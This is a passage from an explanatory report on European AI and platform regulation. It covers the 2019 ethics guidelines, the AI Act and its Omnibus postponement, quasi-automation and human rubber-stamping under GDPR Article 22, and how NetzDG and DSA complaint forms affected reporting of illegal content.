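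### The EU guidelines of 2019

In April 2019 the Commission published AI ethics guidelines written by 52 experts it had appointed from companies, universities and civil society. The guidelines set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination, and added a checklist for developers. The experts derived their principles from fundamental rights, as the Commission had promised. But they also wrote that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and that the guidelines would not deal with lawfulness. Wagner, by contrast, had asked for a framework that explains how it relates to existing law.

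Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the group, described the drafting in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month. By his count, only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months on the "red lines", a list of uses of AI that nobody in Europe should pursue, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger recalls that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" too, and the published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result lukewarm and deliberately vague, but he also thought it was the best document of its kind in the world.

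If he is right, industry members weakened the guidelines, but they did not prevent legislation on the subject. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### The AI Act

Wagner had predicted that the Commission would legislate only after companies had violated its ethical principles often and publicly. But Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, when she was standing for president of the Commission. The guidelines had appeared only three months earlier, so few companies had had time to violate them. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 and a proposal for a law in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024.

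The guidelines influenced this process. In its 2020 paper, the Commission reviewed their seven requirements and found that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Act requires all three for "high-risk" systems, and its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines by name.

The software that refused the loan is high-risk under the Act because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The bank must therefore assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, as must public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk systems. The Council of Europe committee had recommended a broader version of this duty, covering all public administration. The applicant can complain to a supervisory authority and ask the bank to explain what part the software played in its decision, but the Act gives her no right to claim compensation. In 2022 the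 Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The AI Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

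The law is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that it gives stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems, until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stay the same, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed.

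The Omnibus also made the law stricter in places. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a research project's commentary, it eases obligations for smaller organisations but expands restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Supporters of the postponement cited simplification and European competitiveness, and did not offer an ethics code in exchange. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. The delay matters to the loan applicant because, until December 2027, she has to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, and on whatever the bank has promised voluntarily.

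### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe also moved from advice to binding rules. Wagner's committee had asked the organisation, in its last conclusion, to keep working towards common standards. A successor committee commissioned *A Study of the Implications of Advanced Digital Technologies (Including AI Systems)* (Yeung, 2018) to examine who is responsible when such systems harm human rights. The committee also drafted a recommendation to governments, *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, which it finished on 4 November 2019, according to Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability*. In December 2020 another committee agreed a feasibility study for a legal instrument, and in May 2024 the member states' governments adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

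The convention requires states to assess the risks of AI and provide remedies for human rights violations that result from it. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, according to the official explanatory report. A state can therefore join a binding human rights treaty and still leave much of its private sector to self-regulation. Individuals also cannot bring a case under the new convention to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules only on the older European Convention on Human Rights.

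### Whether ethics delayed the law or prepared it

The dates don't settle whether the ethics guidelines delayed regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, ten years after the Commission announced its guidelines. But the guidelines can account for at most the first three of those years, before the Commission proposed the law. Negotiation, transition periods and the Omnibus took up the rest. The EU's general data protection law took more than six years from proposal to application, with no ethics guidelines before it.

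The evidence suggests that the guidelines helped prepare the high-risk duties rather than delay them. The requirements can be traced from the guidelines through the 2020 paper to the Act. There was also probably no comparable law ready in 2018 for ethics to delay, since the Council of Europe's own human rights experts were then advising restraint. The Commission might still have legislated sooner without the guidelines, or more strictly if Metzinger's red lines had survived.

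Liability is a better case for Wagner. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics, including rules on who pays for harm. The Commission announced ethics guidelines the following year but did not propose a directive on AI liability until 2022. It later withdrew the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. In 2024 the EU updated its general law on defective products to cover software, but that law deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, and would not compensate someone for an unfair refusal of a loan. The ethical principles came first and the legal remedy Wagner wanted did not follow, though this sequence does not prove that the guidelines delayed the liability rules.

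## When binding rules are avoided in practice: human rubber stamps and Germany's NetzDG

A law can be in force and still do little for someone who has been harmed. Wagner studied two cases in which the effect of binding rules depended on how an organisation designed its own procedures. In one, a person approves a computer's decision, which may exempt that decision from the rules on automated decisions. In the other, a social network puts its form for legal complaints where few users will find it.

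### Quasi-automation and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

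Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it applies if a bank's software refuses a loan applicant directly. But if the software recommends a refusal and a clerk with hundreds of files clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that a human decided. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls this quasi-automation, meaning that a human formally approves an automated decision without real power to change it. He thinks this can be worse than having no human involved, because the applicant loses her protections and nobody corrects the software.

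The EU's data protection authorities had already advised in 2017 that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. On this reading, the refusal still falls under Article 22 even though a clerk clicked to approve it. Wagner quotes the guidance with approval, but in his abstract he goes further and treats rubber-stamped decisions as beyond the rules. However, the guidance did not bind the courts, and an applicant who cannot see how the bank handles applications will struggle to prove that the clerk approved the refusal without reviewing it.

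### Drivers, border guards and moderators

Wagner's evidence comes from semi-autonomous cars, police searches of air passengers and content moderation at Facebook. His figures are now historical, since their sources date from 2012 to 2017.

Drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated system and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Many emergencies are over sooner. Wagner infers that the driver is there partly to reassure the public and partly so that someone will be liable for an accident.

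EU border guards had on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate. Police software analyses passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, sometimes with social media data bought from private companies. It estimates how likely a passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. Wagner argues that an officer would almost never ignore a lead from this software, partly because the police use each search to test whether the software picks the right people.

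Facebook's moderators had a few seconds per item, and contract workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. Software chose which complaints reached them, and other software checked their answers. But this is the weakest of the three examples, because moderators did decide whether to delete a picture, and Wagner concedes that some of this work could not yet be automated.

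### The seven criteria

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. He does not apply them to his cases one by one, but his account of the border guard allows a rough attempt:

1. Time. The less time people have, the more likely they are to be rubber stamps. Twelve seconds is very little.
2. Qualification. Poorly qualified people are less able to question a machine. Border guards are trained to judge travellers, but Wagner does not say whether anyone trains them to judge statistical predictions.
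3. Liability. Heavy personal liability suggests that the human is there to take the blame. Wagner says officers answer personally for mistakes while the software's developers do not.
4. Support. Psychological and other help with demanding work counts against quasi-automation. Wagner gives no information on this for border guards.
5. Adaptation. It is a bad sign if people must adapt to the system. The guard must, but some officers can adjust the software, for instance by adding whether a passenger paid in cash.
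6. Information. People need everything relevant to the decision. Wagner does not say how much of the data behind a prediction the guard sees.
7. Agency. People must have the authority to change the decision and regularly do so. Wagner believes that officers hardly ever do.

The criteria of time, liability and agency suggest quasi-automation, the evidence on adaptation is mixed, and the other criteria are unknown. Wagner gives no thresholds or weights, so it is unclear whether this is enough to count as quasi-automation. The agency criterion is also hard to interpret, because even a careful reviewer will rarely disagree with software that is right 99 times in 100. An auditor could learn more by inserting known errors into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

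The border case also rests partly on private conversations, which Wagner cites for his claim that officers follow every lead and for his account of their liability. Readers can't verify either. The 12 seconds refer to the ordinary border check, and he assumes that officers have no more time than that for the software's results.

Other evidence suggests that the human reviewers in this case are not rubber stamps. A 2016 EU directive requires a person to review each match from passenger records individually before the police act on it. In a 2022 judgment on that directive, the EU's Court of Justice cited figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that reviewers had found the software wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified. The reviewers work in special units, not at the passport desk, so the officer at the airport may still search everyone whose name reaches him.

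### Binary liability and "just culture"

Wagner traces part of the problem to binary liability, the assumption that either a human or a machine is at fault, never both. If a guard searches the wrong passenger, the guard takes the blame and the police leave the software unchanged. Wagner wants legal assessments to cover the whole system, and the rules for full automation to extend to cases where the human barely has time to decide.

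Wagner takes aviation as his model. A 2014 EU regulation promotes a "just culture", in which pilots and other front-line staff are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. People who do not fear punishment are more willing to report errors, and the airline can then fix the procedure that caused them. Wagner also points to court rulings that hold the organisation liable instead of the individual.

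This would be fairer to the border guard, but it does not by itself help the passenger. Airlines compensate injured passengers under separate rules. Without such rules, a just culture would improve the procedure but leave the victim uncompensated. Wagner also overstates how binary the law is. Courts in many countries can already hold both a negligent driver and the maker of a defective car liable for the same accident. The harder problem is often proving what the software contributed.

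### The SCHUFA judgment and the AI Act

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap that worried Wagner. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having decided anything, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

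The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. This resembles Wagner's agency criterion, since the judges looked at what the score did in practice and not at who signed the refusal letter. But the Court of Justice did not define "strongly", so a bank whose staff overrule the score in a fifth of cases would still not know whether the ruling covers it.

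Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of Wagner's list, but the Act sets no minimum time for a decision. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties too.

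Experiments suggest that reviewers with enough time and authority may still approve unfair decisions. In a study reported in 2025 by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

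The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it, a stricter test than any of Wagner's seven criteria.

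### How Germany's NetzDG worked

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, the NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. According to *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, the government had first negotiated a voluntary code with Facebook, Twitter and Google, and the justice minister pushed for a law after the code appeared to fail. This sequence is close to the one Wagner predicted for AI ethics.

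Tworek and Leerssen (2019) explain in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* that the law made networks with more than two million users in Germany handle complaints about 22 existing offences, including insult and incitement to hatred. It created no new offences. The networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and generally had a week to remove other illegal posts. Those that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. Fines could reach €50 million.

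Twitter and YouTube users who objected to a post could open the ordinary reporting menu and tick a box to make the complaint a legal one. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) describes how Facebook's menu offered only the company's own categories, such as nudity or hate speech. To complain under the NetzDG, a Facebook user had to leave the post, find a link beside the company information and fill in a separate form. The form carried a warning that false statements could be punishable, although Heldt notes that the rule in question does not cover statements to private parties.

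The choice of route mattered because all three companies checked complaints against their own rules first. They considered German criminal law only if the post did not break those rules and the user had complained under the NetzDG. A complaint made through the ordinary route might therefore never get a legal assessment, and it would not appear in the company's NetzDG figures. Company rules thus remained dominant, as Wagner had described in *Global Free Expression*.

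### What the complaint counts show

Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared how Facebook and Twitter implemented NetzDG. They examined the companies' complaint forms and published reports, and linked the differences to "dark patterns", design techniques that manipulate users. They also counted the clicks a user needed for each kind of complaint. They found that both companies nudged people towards the terms of service, but only Facebook kept the legal form on a separate page.

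Heldt gives the number of NetzDG complaints for 2018:

| Platform | Where users found the legal complaint | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | In the reporting menu | 264,818 | 256,462 |
| YouTube | In the reporting menu | 214,827 | 250,957 |
| Facebook | On a separate page | 886 | 500 |

Twitter received about 300 times as many complaints as Facebook in the first half of the year, although Facebook had more users. Digiday, a trade publication, reported a higher figure for Facebook of 1,704 complaints in that period, probably because one complaint could cover several posts. The European Audiovisual Observatory likewise counts 1,048 reported offences in Facebook's 500 complaints for the second half. The gap between the two companies is still very large when the higher figures are used.

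Tworek and Leerssen conclude that the design of the form had "massive impacts". This is very likely right, since the two platforms with built-in forms had similar totals and the one with a separate form had hardly any. But the three companies also differed in their users, their content and their own rules. Facebook's warning about false statements may also have put people off, and the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to the warning and how much to the hidden link. A better test would be to move the form on one platform and count complaints before and after. Even on a single platform, though, complaint numbers can change a great deal. Twitter's reached 811,469 in the second half of 2020, according to the legal journal Justice, more than three times the figure of two years earlier.

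The counts are even less useful for judging how much illegal speech stayed online. Facebook may have removed many posts after ordinary complaints, and Heldt thinks the law achieved its main aim of faster removal even there. Andres and Slivko studied tweets and found that the NetzDG could influence the prevalence of hate speech. The legal form was easy to reach on Twitter, so their result may not hold for Facebook.

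Many critics had feared the opposite failure, that companies would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. In the first reports, Twitter removed 11% of the content that users complained about, Facebook 21% and YouTube 27%. These rates make it unlikely that companies deleted whatever users reported, but nobody can tell whether they removed too much or too little without knowing how many complaints were justified.

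### The regulator's response

In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for failing to meet the law's transparency requirements. The case partly concerned the design of the reporting form. Facebook had steered users towards its own reporting menu and left complaints made there out of its report, so the public saw a misleadingly small number of complaints. Wagner and colleagues treat the case as an early sign that regulators could act against manipulative design. By 2021 the office had fined Facebook twice.

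The law was partly to blame, because it required an "easily recognisable, directly accessible" procedure without saying where to put it or obliging companies to build it into their existing menus. The German government (2020) acknowledged in a draft amendment the need to clarify how user-friendly the reporting channels had to be. The amended law of 2021 required companies to make the procedure easy to recognise while a user is looking at the post, and to distinguish in their reports between complaints decided under company rules and those decided under the NetzDG.

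Facebook thus weakened a binding rule for several years at little cost, since its €2 million fine was 4% of the maximum. But a public authority could punish the company and parliament could rewrite the rule, neither of which would have been possible with an ethics code.

### Reporting under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely superseded the NetzDG in 2024, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Article 16 of the DSA requires online platforms to provide an "easy to access" and "user-friendly" way to report illegal content. The preamble adds that this should be at least as easy to find and use as the process for reporting a breach of the platform's own terms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

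In *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025) studied how this worked in practice. They held 12 interviews with 15 people from regulators, a public authority and organisations that represent users or report content. In each interview, they showed diagrams of the reporting screens Facebook and TikTok used in May 2024 and asked for comments.

The paper's main finding, which gives it its title, is that the forms require some legal knowledge, although the experts thought nobody should expect ordinary users to know the law. Users must first decide whether a post is illegal or merely breaks the platform's rules, then choose a legal category and explain why the post is unlawful. They usually have to give a name and email address, which may deter anyone who fears retaliation. One regulator said that even lawyers found it hard to decide whether some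 posts were criminal. However, one legal adviser did not think platforms expected much legal knowledge.

Facebook's form for Germany, shown in a screenshot in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), lists sections of the criminal code, including "treasonous forgery" and "forgery of data intended to provide proof". Both offences were already on the NetzDG's list. Facebook used different forms in France, Austria, Germany and the rest of the EU, which none of the experts interviewed, including the regulators, had known before the interviews.

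Sekwenz and colleagues also counted the steps in the menus. If their paired figures give the shortest and longest paths, Facebook's route for breaches of the platform's rules took 2 to 4 steps and its legal route took 6 to 23. TikTok's routes took 2 to 4 and 2 to 3. Facebook therefore chose a long legal route that the DSA did not force on it.

The study is limited because the researchers recruited experts through professional contacts and spoke to no ordinary users. They also acknowledge that their diagrams, which highlighted particular legal problems, may have influenced the discussion. Das NETTZ (2025), a German network against online hate, did study users. In its study, use of the legal channel was 9% on Meta's platforms, 11% on X and only 2% on TikTok. Users said the option was hard to find behind the platform's own categories, and many picked the first category that fitted. Still, about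 two-thirds found the reporting process clear.

Hardly anyone used TikTok's legal route even though it was short, which is hard to explain by the number of clicks alone. The order of the options and users' uncertainty about the law may matter more.

Platforms also have a reason to prefer complaints under their own rules. A sufficiently precise and well-founded notice of illegal content can give a platform "actual knowledge" of that content, and the platform may become liable if it then fails to act. *Follow me to unregulated waters*, an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, argues that companies cannot avoid this liability by labelling a report as merely a complaint about a breach of their terms, because the label does not determine the report's legal nature. If courts accept this argument, companies will gain less by hiding the form for reporting illegal content.

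The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over its reporting mechanism in April 2024, as Das NETTZ notes. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram imposed unnecessary steps on people who reported illegal content and appeared to use dark patterns. Wagner and his co-authors had made much the same criticism of Facebook's NetzDG form in 2020.
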